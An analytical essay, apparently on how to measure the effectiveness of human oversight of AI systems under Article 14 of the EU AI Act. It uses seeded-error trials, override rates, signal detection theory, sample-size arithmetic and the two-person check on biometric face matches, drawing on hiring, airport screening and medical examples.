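Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. An overseer may lack it because she is exhausted, or because the job is so dull that nobody could stay attentive. The obvious things to inspect are her roster, her breaks and the number of applications she handles per day.

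Fitting intentions are the hardest to check, and little in the law corresponds to them directly, because it regulates what people do rather than what they want. But some bad intentions have visible causes. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If she can correct an unfair shortlist only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. An inspector can find out what her employer rewards, even though her intentions can't be observed directly. Faas and colleagues add that designers cannot stop someone with ill intentions, though more motivating work may make good intentions more likely.

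An inspection can more easily show that an oversight arrangement is inadequate than that it is adequate. If nurses need 45 seconds to read a case and the insulin pump allows 20, an inspector can reject the design without a trial. Approval is harder because Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given context. They list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, from intervention options to time pressure, and acknowledge that linking such factors to the four conditions can require considerable empirical research. For example, they expect explanations of a system to improve epistemic access, but in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not significantly help clinicians who received biased AI predictions. An inspector who counted explanations as a strength could therefore approve a feature that does not improve oversight.

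### Trials before release

The software company would run a trial before release to measure how many deliberately inserted errors recruiters catch. It should use people who screen applications for a living and train them as its customers would. Makers of medical devices already run usability tests with representative users before selling a product.

What the trial proves depends largely on who takes part and under what conditions. The company's own developers know where the program fails, so they would do better than the recruiters who will use it. Recruiters with forty applications a day may catch errors that those with four hundred would miss, so the company should test at the highest workload its instructions allow. The task also differs between systems. Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast autonomous vehicles, which may demand attention over long periods, with hiring and lending, where overseers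 may need training in ethical reasoning. A one-hour trial could suit a hiring program but would reveal little about how well someone can monitor a vehicle all night.

A trial can also compare designs. Half of the recruiters could see each score immediately, and the other half only after entering their own view. The comparison can give the company a reason to choose one interface over the other even if nobody has agreed on a pass mark.

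EU law already requires a similar test for explosive detection dogs. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which sets detailed aviation security rules, allows a dog and its handler to screen luggage only after they have been approved both separately and as a team. As the rules stood in January 2020, the approval procedure had to simulate each area where the team would work and measure whether the handler interpreted the dog's reactions correctly. Approval lasted at most 12 months.

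The comparison is useful because the handler, like the recruiter, acts on signals from a detector whose inner workings she cannot see. Testing the dog's nose and the handler's knowledge separately would not show whether she notices when the dog has found something. But an authority can test every dog team, whereas a software company may never meet most of the recruiters who use its program. The company can test only a sample of people, who may differ from its customers' staff.

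Participants in a trial also know they are being tested, so they probably pay more attention than usual, and the result is likely to be optimistic.

### Why override rates mislead

Once a system is in use, the easiest thing to monitor is how often overseers override it. The system needs to record both its proposal and the person's final decision, as AESIA recommends, so that the deployer can calculate the rate automatically. A low override rate can result from either an excellent system or an inattentive overseer. The table shows three recruiters who each override 2% of 1,000 decisions.

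| Wrong decisions by the program | Errors the recruiter corrects | Correct decisions she overrides | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 2% | 40 |

The first recruiter is perfect, the second misses nine errors out of ten, and the third makes the results worse. In general, if a share *e* of the outputs is wrong, and the overseer corrects a share *c* of these and wrongly overrides a share *w* of the rest, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*. We can't work out *e*, *c* and *w* from the override rate alone. A high rate is not good evidence of effective oversight either, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment rejected much of the advice they received without choosing better applicants.

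The override rate also depends on how much trouble an override causes. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who have to file a report after each override may leave a wrong output in place if they think they could not explain the change well. If a supermarket started requiring such reports, its override rate could fall even though the program had not changed. If an authority expected a minimum rate, managers could meet it by telling recruiters to change a few borderline scores.

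Override rates are still useful as a warning sign. If a recruiter's rate drops from 5% to 1% in a month and the program has not been updated, someone should find out why. A second person could independently review a random sample of her decisions, including those where she agreed with the program. This takes time, but it gives an estimate of how many errors she missed.

### Fictional threats at airports

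Many airports test screeners more directly, using threat image projection, because real bombs are too rare to judge screeners by how many they find. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real bag, or shows a complete image of a bag with a weapon inside.

Under the European Commission's rules, again in their January 2020 wording, the screener gets no warning that an image is fictional. After she responds or fails to respond, a message shows whether she caught the fictional threat. Each screener logs in with a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months, twice the minimum for deployers' logs under the AI Act. The national authority regularly checks that the images are realistic and up to date. The regulation is still current, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* made minor amendments to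 it in February 2026.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. The fictional threats can also keep screeners alert, since people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, and the messages give screeners feedback they almost never get from real bags.

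At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the fictional threats on average. That figure may overstate how well they would detect real threats, because a screener who spots an odd-looking image would not necessarily spot a real gun. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about a third to be unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images that showed loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those that showed a bag. The researchers still conclude that the method serves its purpose, since screeners found most of the images realistic.

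Test images also become outdated. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority requires 10% of the images in an approved library to be changed before the library can be approved again, according to its web page *Threat image projection*.

### Seeded errors in other workplaces

Much of this could carry over to hiring. The software company could add a fictional application to the recruiter's queue, with ten years of experience in the original document and none in the program's summary. If she rejected it, a message would tell her about the missing years, and the program would delete the application before sending any letters. The company would need to keep the fictional applicant out of the ranking so that no real applicant moved down the list. It would also need to write new cases regularly.

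Giving a real applicant a false score would be much riskier. If the recruiter missed the error and the program failed to withdraw it, the applicant could lose an interview because of a test. Fictional cases that cannot trigger real action would avoid the danger that leads AESIA to keep its forced error mode out of live use. They would also meet the EDPS's condition that artificial anomalies harm no one.

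Other features of airport screening are harder to copy:

- A gun in a bag is a gun, but people may disagree about whether a shortlist is unfair. Seeded errors work best for mistakes with a clear ground truth, such as missing data or mixed-up files.
- The fictional threats test whether a screener can find something in an image. To test for automation bias, the case must also include a wrong output that the overseer might accept.
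- A screener sees a large number of bags, and none of them belongs to anyone she knows. A nurse on a small ward would recognise a fictional patient immediately, and responding to a false alert would take her away from real ones. A hospital would do better to test her in a simulated ward.
- Screeners expect fictional threats all the time. If a supermarket used seeded errors for only one week a year, its recruiters might be unusually careful that week, and the result would say little about the rest of the year.

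### What small firms can afford

Langer, Lazar and Baum worry that small businesses without a compliance department will be unsure how to comply, and may avoid AI as a result. The Act lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, but this does not reduce the cost of running a trial.

If the software company pays 20 recruiters €150 each for half a day and hires a specialist for ten days at €800 a day, the trial costs €11,000. That is less than 0.1% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €20 million, but 5.5% for a start-up with a turnover of €200,000. Running the trial for each of four updates a year would cost the start-up 22% of its turnover.

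The start-up may not even control when its product changes. Punzi and colleagues study hiring systems built on another company's language model, and note that an update to that model can change the scores. They also find that model developers may not share enough technical information for companies using their models to demonstrate compliance. Performance tests are less affected by this lack of information, because a tester can count how many wrong scores recruiters catch without knowing how the model produced them.

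Not every update needs a new trial with people. The company could first run the new version on a fixed set of applications and compare its errors with the old version's. If the interface is the same and the program makes the same kinds of mistake about as often, the earlier result probably still applies. If the program makes new kinds of mistake, the company needs to test whether recruiters notice them.

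Small firms could also share the cost of writing cases. An industry association or a public authority could maintain a library of fictional applications with known errors, much as airports draw on stored images. The association or authority would have to keep some cases secret and replace others regularly, or providers would design their programs to flag exactly those errors.

### Connecting the provider's test with the deployer's

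The deployer chooses the overseers and their workload, so oversight that works well in a trial may still fail at a particular supermarket, and a poor result there does not prove that the product is bad.

Using the same cases twice would help with this. The software company would run its trial before release and publish the result and the test conditions, for example that recruiters who read 80 applications a day caught 70% of the seeded errors. The supermarket would then give its own recruiters a shorter version of the trial before they start, using the forced error mode that AESIA proposes.

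Comparing the two results could help establish who is responsible for a failure, which Laux and Ruschemeier found unclear. If the company's participants caught 70% of the errors and the supermarket's recruiters catch 30%, the likely causes are training, workload or the choice of staff, which the supermarket largely controls. If both groups catch only 30%, the interface is the more likely cause, and the company should have noticed before the sale. With only a handful of recruiters, though, chance alone could produce a large difference.

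The software company also needs to know when its customers get poor results, because the Act requires providers to keep monitoring their systems after they sell them. Punzi and colleagues include a question about how the provider and the deployer divide responsibility for collecting and analysing logs for this purpose. The two companies could settle this in their contract. The supermarket would report how many seeded errors its recruiters catch, and the software company would tell the supermarket when an update requires a new test.

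## How can an overseer's performance be measured?

A tester has to count both how many wrong outputs an overseer catches and how many correct ones she overrides. Neither number means much alone, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Together they show how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Whether her oversight reduces harm also depends on how often the system fails and how serious each kind of mistake is.

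### What counts as success

Gaube and colleagues' three ways for oversight to succeed run from the least to the most demanding, and each needs its own measurement.

| Level | What the overseer does | What to measure | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | Takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits | Share of failures in which she takes over in time | Time available before harm occurs |
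| Error detection | Finds wrong outputs and overrides them | Share of wrong outputs she catches, and share of correct ones she overrides | The system without an overseer |
| Synergy | Relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong | Accuracy of person and system together | The person alone and the system alone |

Handover is easy to measure when a failure is obvious, such as a frozen screen, but much harder when the system keeps producing plausible answers. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The system was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Afterwards, only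 six participants reported noticing the decline, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

For a hiring program, the most important level is error detection, because such a program rarely fails in a way that requires a handover. Synergy goes beyond what Article 14 requires.

### Sensitivity and criterion

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing error detection with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. Here the signal is an error by the AI system. Each output the overseer reviews has one of four results.

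| | She overrides it | She accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The output is correct | False alarm, or wrongful override | Correct acceptance |

The theory assumes that every output looks suspicious to her to some degree. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. She overrides an output when her suspicion passes a certain level.

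Her performance therefore has two parts. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion, which Langer and colleagues call response bias, is how much suspicion she needs before she overrides. A tester can calculate both from the hit rate *H* (the share of wrong outputs she overrides) and the false alarm rate *F* (the share of correct outputs she overrides):

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
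- criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.10) is about −1.28. A *d′* of 0 means she overrides wrong and correct outputs equally often, so her overrides are no better than chance. She is reluctant to override if *c* is positive and quick to override if it is negative. These formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs.

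### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The software company gives a recruiter 200 test cases, in which 40 of the program's outputs are wrong and 160 are right. She overrides 28 of the wrong outputs, a hit rate of 0.70, and 16 of the right ones, a false alarm rate of 0.10. Her *d′* is therefore 0.524 + 1.282, or about 1.81, and her *c* is about 0.38.

A simple accuracy score would hide the overseer's mistakes. She reaches the right answer in 86% of cases, but she would have reached it in 80% by accepting every output.

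Suppose that she took this test after a briefing on automation bias, and that in an equivalent test before the briefing she had overridden 20 of the 40 wrong outputs and 6 of the 160 right ones.

| | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs overridden | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the briefing | 20 of 40 | 6 of 160 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| After the briefing | 28 of 40 | 16 of 160 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

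After the briefing, the overseer caught 70% of errors, up from 50%, but her sensitivity (her ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones) hardly changed. The briefing mainly lowered her criterion, the threshold at which she overrides an output, so she became readier to override correct outputs too. A general warning is likely to have this effect because it gives her no new information about which outputs are wrong. Showing her the original application beside the extracted data could raise her sensitivity.

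An experiment on interface design found a similar pattern. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no AI assistance, some saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI tools but saw no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in sensitivity, which is the ability to distinguish sets that contain the theme from sets that don't. But participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they needed.

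That experiment shows that a design can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing their accuracy. Because the signal was a theme in the words rather than an error by the AI, the experiment does not show which way a warning would move a recruiter's criterion.

### From the test to real work

Suppose that in real use the hiring program produces 10,000 outputs and 2% of them are wrong. If the recruiter keeps the hit rate and false alarm rate from her test, she catches 140 of the 200 errors and misses 60. She also wrongly overrides 980 of the 9,800 correct outputs, so only one in eight of her overrides is right. In total, 1,040 decisions are wrong, compared with 200 if nobody had overseen the program.

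This calculation assumes that the outputs are yes-or-no decisions, so overriding a wrong one always produces the right answer. It also assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, that the recruiter behaves at work as she did in the test, and that every mistake counts equally.

That last assumption is often false. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a wrongful override, the harm is 200*k* without an overseer and 60*k* + 980 with one, so oversight reduces harm when *k* is greater than 7. The next table compares different criteria for a recruiter whose sensitivity stays at 1.81.

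| Overseer | Errors missed | Wrongful overrides | Wrong decisions | Harm if a missed error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Recruiter as tested | 60 | 980 | 1,040 | 1,580 |
| More cautious, overriding 1% of correct outputs | 140 | 98 | 238 | 1,498 |
| Best criterion if all mistakes count equally | 179 | 11 | 190 | 1,801 |

The tested recruiter is much worse than no overseer if all mistakes count equally, but clearly better than none if a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm. As the last row shows, even if she adjusted her criterion to the ideal level of caution for when all mistakes count equally, she would reduce the number of wrong decisions by only 5%. To do much better, she would need greater sensitivity, which might come from better information or more skill.

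Participants in a test need to know how serious each mistake is, or they may choose a criterion they would not use at work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports a series of experiments in which non-experts did a simulated medical task. The experiments found no evidence that the type of error an AI system made affected participants' willingness to follow it. This may be because the participants did not weigh false positives and false negatives differently, whereas physicians typically do.

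### Automation bias or lack of skill?

The recruiter in the example missed 12 of 40 errors. She may have relied too much on the program, or she may be unable to judge those applications. To find out which, the company can give the same cases to a control group of similar recruiters who see the applications but not the program's outputs.

If the control group also gets about 12 of the 40 cases wrong, the problem is mainly a lack of skill or information. If it gets only two wrong, the program's advice probably misled the overseers in about ten cases. The control group should also judge the other 160 cases, because the advice may help people when it is right.

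The distinction matters because each problem has a different remedy. A company can respond to automation bias by changing how and when it shows the output. If recruiters lack skill, the company needs to train them better or use different people. If they lack information, Gaube and colleagues suggest checking whether overseers have the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. For example, a recruiter may have no access to the original application, may never open it, or may open it and misunderstand a foreign diploma.

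It also matters legally. The clause on automation bias concerns only errors that recruiters miss because of the advice, while the general duty in Article 14(1) also covers errors they miss for other reasons.

A company without enough recruiters for a control group can ask each participant to judge a case, then show the output and let her change her mind. This allows it to measure reliance in both directions:

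- Over-reliance is the share of her correct first answers that she abandons after seeing a wrong output.
- Under-reliance is the share of her wrong first answers that she keeps after seeing a correct output.

These measures are more useful than the rate of agreement, which Benk and Miller describe as a common way to evaluate reliance. But judging the case first may change how participants use the advice, so the results apply best to a product whose users also judge the case first.

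Schlicker and colleagues used this method with half of their participants, who classified each recording before seeing the AI system's advice and again afterwards. Across both groups, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly with the system's help in the first block and 58% in the last. The answers given before seeing the advice did not get significantly worse. The participants therefore still had the skill to classify the recordings, and much of the decline came from following bad advice.

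The experiment also casts doubt on hiding the program's score until the recruiter has formed a view, a remedy that looks promising for hiring. In the last block, participants who judged the recordings before seeing the advice got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the system's advertised accuracy of 96% may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. That explanation is tentative, and the groups had only 24 people each, but a provider should still test the remedy on its own users before relying on it.

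### How many cases a test needs

Forty seeded errors give only a rough estimate of how well the recruiter detects errors. If she catches 28 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82% for her hit rate and from about 1.3 to 2.3 for *d′*.

To show that an overseer has a high hit rate, a company needs to test her on enough errors that she would be unlikely to pass by luck. A recruiter who catches only 90% of errors has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 out of 29. A perfect score on 29 errors therefore supports a hit rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. To support a hit rate of at least 95%, she would have to catch 59 out of 59. A test that allows one miss needs considerably more errors to support the same hit rate.

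| Hit rate to support at 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed with no misses | Seeded errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |

The test also needs many correct outputs. With a 2% error rate and a 70% hit rate, the recruiter reduces the number of wrong decisions only if she overrides fewer than 1 in 70 correct outputs. To show with 95% confidence that she meets this limit, the company would have to give her at least 209 correct outputs, even if she overrode none of them. The 160 in the example would therefore be too few.

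These figures apply to one person and treat every judgement as independent. To make a claim about recruiters in general, the company has to test many of them, and extra cases cannot fully replace extra people. Suppose 20 recruiters each judge the same 40 errors and catch 70% on average. That produces 800 judgements, but those by the same recruiter tend to be alike. If the correlation between a recruiter's judgements is 0.1, the 800 are equivalent to only 800/(1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 163, independent judgements, and the interval is roughly 63% to 77%.

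An average can also hide large differences between recruiters. If half of them catch 95% of errors and the other half catch 45%, an applicant's chances depend on who opens the file. The company should therefore report the spread of individual results as well as the average.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In the worked example, 20% of the test outputs were wrong, compared with 2% in real use. An overseer can do much better in such a test than in real use, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early visual search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

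Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar gap among professionals. Over nine months, they secretly added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Even with these added, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

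| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases wrongly reported as abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in their normal work, and all six readers found seven of these in the laboratory. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that research consistently finds that the rarity of targets mainly changes people's criterion, not their sensitivity. People who expect few targets demand more evidence before they report one. If this happened to the recruiter, she might move from the second row of the table on different criteria to the third, catching 30% of errors instead of 70% and making far fewer wrongful overrides. The company's test would then be wrong about both rates,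 even if it had measured her sensitivity correctly.

The tendency to miss rare targets is difficult to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, such as making them work in pairs or respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms.

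Feedback can make the problem worse if it reminds people how rare targets are. In experiments Caruso and colleagues describe on identifying abnormal blood cells, feedback made both novices and experts more reluctant to report rare cells. Without feedback, their threshold for reporting a cell did not shift significantly. A recruiter who gets a message after every application might therefore learn that the program is nearly always right. Sending messages only about seeded errors, as is done for airport screeners, might avoid this because it draws attention to the errors.

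The best way to make the test more realistic is to add seeded errors slowly to normal work. If the company adds 40 of them to 10,000 real outputs, the share of wrong outputs rises only from 2% to about 2.4%. A recruiter who handles 400 applications a day would review them all in about five weeks. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method for routine quality checks, though they found it laborious because they had to invent names, numbers and medical records and keep the results out of official files.

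Seeding, or inserting test cases, is mainly a way to measure performance and may not improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

### Test conditions, new staff and new versions

People may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. The mammogram experiment cannot fully separate this effect from the effect of rare cancers, because the two settings differed in both respects. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since they would expect radiologists to try harder when real patients seem to be involved. The same may not be true of recruiters whose employer will see the test results.

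A short test also leaves out the monotony that Faas and colleagues associate with monitoring AI systems for long periods. The company could compare an overseer's performance in the first and last hours of a shift, or in the first and sixth months, instead of reporting one average.

A test result applies only to the people, program version and workload tested. Suppose a supermarket's 20 recruiters catch 70% of errors on average, five of them leave, and their replacements catch 50%. The team's average falls to 65%. A new test with 40 seeded errors would probably not detect the drop, because its margin of error is much larger than five points. The supermarket would do better to test each new recruiter and combine results over several months.

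Recruiters may not notice if a new version of the program makes more errors, as the physicians' experience with the failing AI system suggests. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor data from many cases for such changes. In hiring, the software company could track the program's rejection rate for each group of applicants and investigate sudden shifts.

### Cases without an agreed answer

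Langer and colleagues argue that signal detection theory still works for unfair outputs, but only after someone chooses a standard of fairness. Empirical work on this has barely begun. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) describes its analysis as a first step towards applying the theory to data, rather than using it as a metaphor for how people recognise discrimination.

The choice of standard can change an overseer's score greatly. Suppose a recruiter reviews 50 shortlists and objects to 12. Under the provider's rule on selection rates, 20 of the shortlists are unfair, and she objected to 10 of these, or 50%. A panel of lawyers considers only 10 unfair, and she objected to nine of these, or 90%.

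| Standard | Unfair lists caught | Fair lists wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's rule | 10 of 20 (50%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| Panel of lawyers | 9 of 10 (90%) | 3 of 40 (8%) |

She made the same 12 objections in both rows. The company could report both results if it chose the standards before the test. It could also use only lists on which the rule and the panel agree. This would make the test easier than the job, so the company should disclose how many lists it left out.

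### Who could set a pass mark, and on what grounds?

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible criteria for successful oversight. The first is that people and AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do at least as well as people alone. In their experiment, when the AI system was right 90% of the time, participants with its help did worse than the system, so they met only the second criterion. When the system became less reliable, they did better than it but worse than people without its help, so they met only the first.

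For Article 14, the natural minimum is to compare people using the AI with the AI alone. Comparing them with people working without it is also useful. If recruiters choose better without the program, the supermarket has a good reason not to use it, even if they correct some of its errors when they do use it.

Neither comparison ensures that the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider could derive a stricter pass mark from its risk assessment under Article 9. Suppose the software company decides that at most 80 uncorrected errors per 10,000 outputs are acceptable. Its program makes 200, so recruiters have to catch at least 60%. The recruiter who caught 28 out of 40 errors scored 70%, but the confidence interval starts at 55%, so the test does not establish that she meets the pass mark. If she had caught 70 out of 100, the interval would start just above 60%.

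The pass mark also needs a limit on wrongful overrides, which depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to override a correct output. An overseer who catches 70% of errors could wrongly override at most 1 in 70 correct outputs if both mistakes count equally, but about 1 in 7 if a missed error counts ten times as much.

The Act leaves the threshold to the provider, which knows its product best but saves money if the threshold is low. The provider has little reason to give enough weight to the harm to applicants. A European standard could fix the method for deriving a threshold, but a single number for hiring programs and insulin pumps would make little sense. A public authority that knows the sector is better placed to set the weights or a minimum hit rate, because it can consult applicants and employers and answer publicly for the choice. The supermarket could still demand a higher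 threshold in its contract.

Whoever sets the mark also has to control the difficulty of the test, because a provider can reach almost any hit rate by choosing obvious errors. An independent body could choose the cases. The mark could instead be set relative to the control group, for example by requiring overseers to catch at least 90% as many errors as similar recruiters who never saw the program's output. Easy cases would raise both groups' scores, so the provider would gain little by choosing them. But overseers could pass the relative mark even if both groups missed most of the errors, because it measures only the effect of the advice. The provider would therefore also have to meet the mark based on acceptable risk.

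## Can the two-person check on biometric identification be tested?

The two-person check in Article 14(5) is the easiest part of the article to test, because it specifies how many people must act and what the deployer must not do until they have, and because a tester can know in advance whether two photographs show the same person. A software test can show that two people approved a match before the system released it, but a test with people is needed to find out whether they would have noticed a false match.

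### The rule and the systems it covers

Under paragraph 5, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a deployer may not act or decide on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule applies to remote biometric identification systems. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page says these identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The data usually come from faces, but can also come from voice or gait.

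The EU AI Act's two-person rule excludes biometric verification, which only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone recognises its owner. The European Commission also excludes a stadium entrance where each visitor has to step in front of a camera that looks for banned fans, because it counts stepping forward as active involvement. *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2025), an international standard for systems that identify people passively, covers stadium cameras that pick out wanted people as they walk in. Whether the two-person rule applies at a stadium can therefore depend on whether the camera is placed so that visitors have to step in front of it.

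Article 5 bans some remote biometric identification. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only if the identification is remote, happens in real time, takes place in a publicly accessible space and serves law enforcement. A police search of old recordings falls outside the ban, and so does a private company's watchlist, although other laws may still forbid it.

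One example in the ISO/IEC standard is a casino that looks for problem gamblers. Suppose a casino may lawfully use cameras above its gaming floor to compare 5,000 visitors a day with a list of 2,000 people who have asked it to keep them out. That makes 10 million comparisons a day. If the algorithm wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people, the casino gets about ten false alerts a day, and each could lead a guard to throw out an innocent customer.

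### How well people check face matches

Untrained people catch most false matches, but they miss more of those that an algorithm makes at a high security setting. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, had 801 untrained volunteers judge whether pairs of high-quality photographs showed the same person. Each volunteer saw three pairs that did and nine that showed different people whom one of four commercial algorithms would match at a given security setting. The volunteers did not know the algorithm's decisions. They wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the lowest security setting and 21% at the highest.

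A strict setting filters out the pairs that people can easily tell apart and leaves the lookalikes, so reviewers wrongly accept a larger share of the remaining false matches but fewer in total. At one false match per 1,000 comparisons, a million comparisons produce 1,000 false matches, and a reviewer who accepts 8.5% of them lets 85 through. At one per 100,000, they produce ten, and a reviewer who accepts 21% lets about two through. An assessor who looked only at the reviewers' error rate would therefore prefer the looser setting, even though it lets more false matches through.

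The reviewers' error rates also varied nearly twofold between the four algorithms, even though the algorithms were about equally accurate. A provider therefore has to test reviewers on false matches from its own algorithm, at the setting its customers will use. The volunteers failed to confirm about a third of the true matches, though the high share of false matches in the test may have made them suspicious.

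Job experience is poor evidence that a reviewer is competent. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of Australian Passport Office staff. Participants saw an applicant's photograph and eight similar faces that the software had picked from a large passport database. They had 18 seconds to decide which face, if any, was the applicant's.

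| Group | Number of people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who use the software in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The officers had served for eight years on average and did no better than untrained people. Length of service had no significant relationship with accuracy, and individual staff scored between 20% and 85%. The examiners did much better, but the study could not establish whether this was due to training, feedback or natural ability. The task was also harder than judging a single pair, and many of the photographs were taken years apart. To find out whether its reviewers are competent, a casino should test each of them rather than rely on their certificates.

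### How far the algorithm's answer sways reviewers

In practice, reviewers usually know that the algorithm has proposed a match. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), Barragan, Howard and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of faces labelled "same person" or "different people". The labels were random, but the volunteers believed an algorithm had produced them. In some conditions, a digital mask covered part of one face. The table shows how often volunteers accepted two different people as the same person.

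| Condition | Label said "different people" | Label said "same person" |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 16% | 21% |
| Mask | 13% | 33% |
| Mask, volunteers told the algorithm was 65% accurate | 24% | 29% |
| Mask, volunteers told it was 95% accurate | 21% | 32% |

Without masks, the difference between the two labels was not statistically significant. With masks, a wrong "same person" label more than doubled the error rate. People apparently rely on the algorithm more when faces are harder to see, which is a concern for images from a ceiling camera.

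Telling reviewers about the algorithm's errors would probably do little to help them in the two-person check. They see only the matches that the algorithm has proposed, so only the "same person" column matters. When that label was wrong, volunteers who had been told about the errors still accepted 29% to 32% of the pairs, compared with 33% without the notice. Barragan and colleagues conclude that the notice reduces the algorithm's influence. The gap between the columns did shrink, but mostly because volunteers made more mistakes when the label correctly said "different people".

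Telling people to ignore the algorithm may not help either. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed wrong labels even after the researchers told them to disregard the labels. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reviews the few studies of people and algorithms working together on such pairs, and concludes that their joint performance is far from ideal.

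### What "separately" is worth

A second reviewer who sees that the first has already clicked "confirm" is likely to be less critical. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw an earlier decision supposedly made by a person, and others saw one supposedly made by a computer. The two kinds of decision swayed the volunteers' ratings equally.

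The following arithmetic is the author's own. Suppose each casino reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of false matches. If the two judge independently, both accept 1% of false matches (0.10 × 0.10). If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise, both accept 5.5% (0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10)). The second reviewer then catches 45% of the first reviewer's mistakes instead of 90%.

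Reviewers who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because some pairs of faces are hard for everyone to tell apart. Suppose nine out of ten false matches each fool 5% of reviewers, and the tenth, a close lookalike, fools 55%. A single reviewer still accepts 10% of false matches on average, but both reviewers now accept 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or about 3.3%, of them. The last column of the table applies these rates to the casino's ten false alerts a day.

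| Arrangement | False matches accepted | Customers wrongly thrown out in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 100 |
| Two independent reviewers | 1% | 10 |
| Two reviewers who never confer, with some pairs harder than others | 3.3% | 33 |
| Second reviewer follows the first half the time | 5.5% | 55 |
| Second reviewer follows half the time, and some pairs are harder | 6.6% | 66 |

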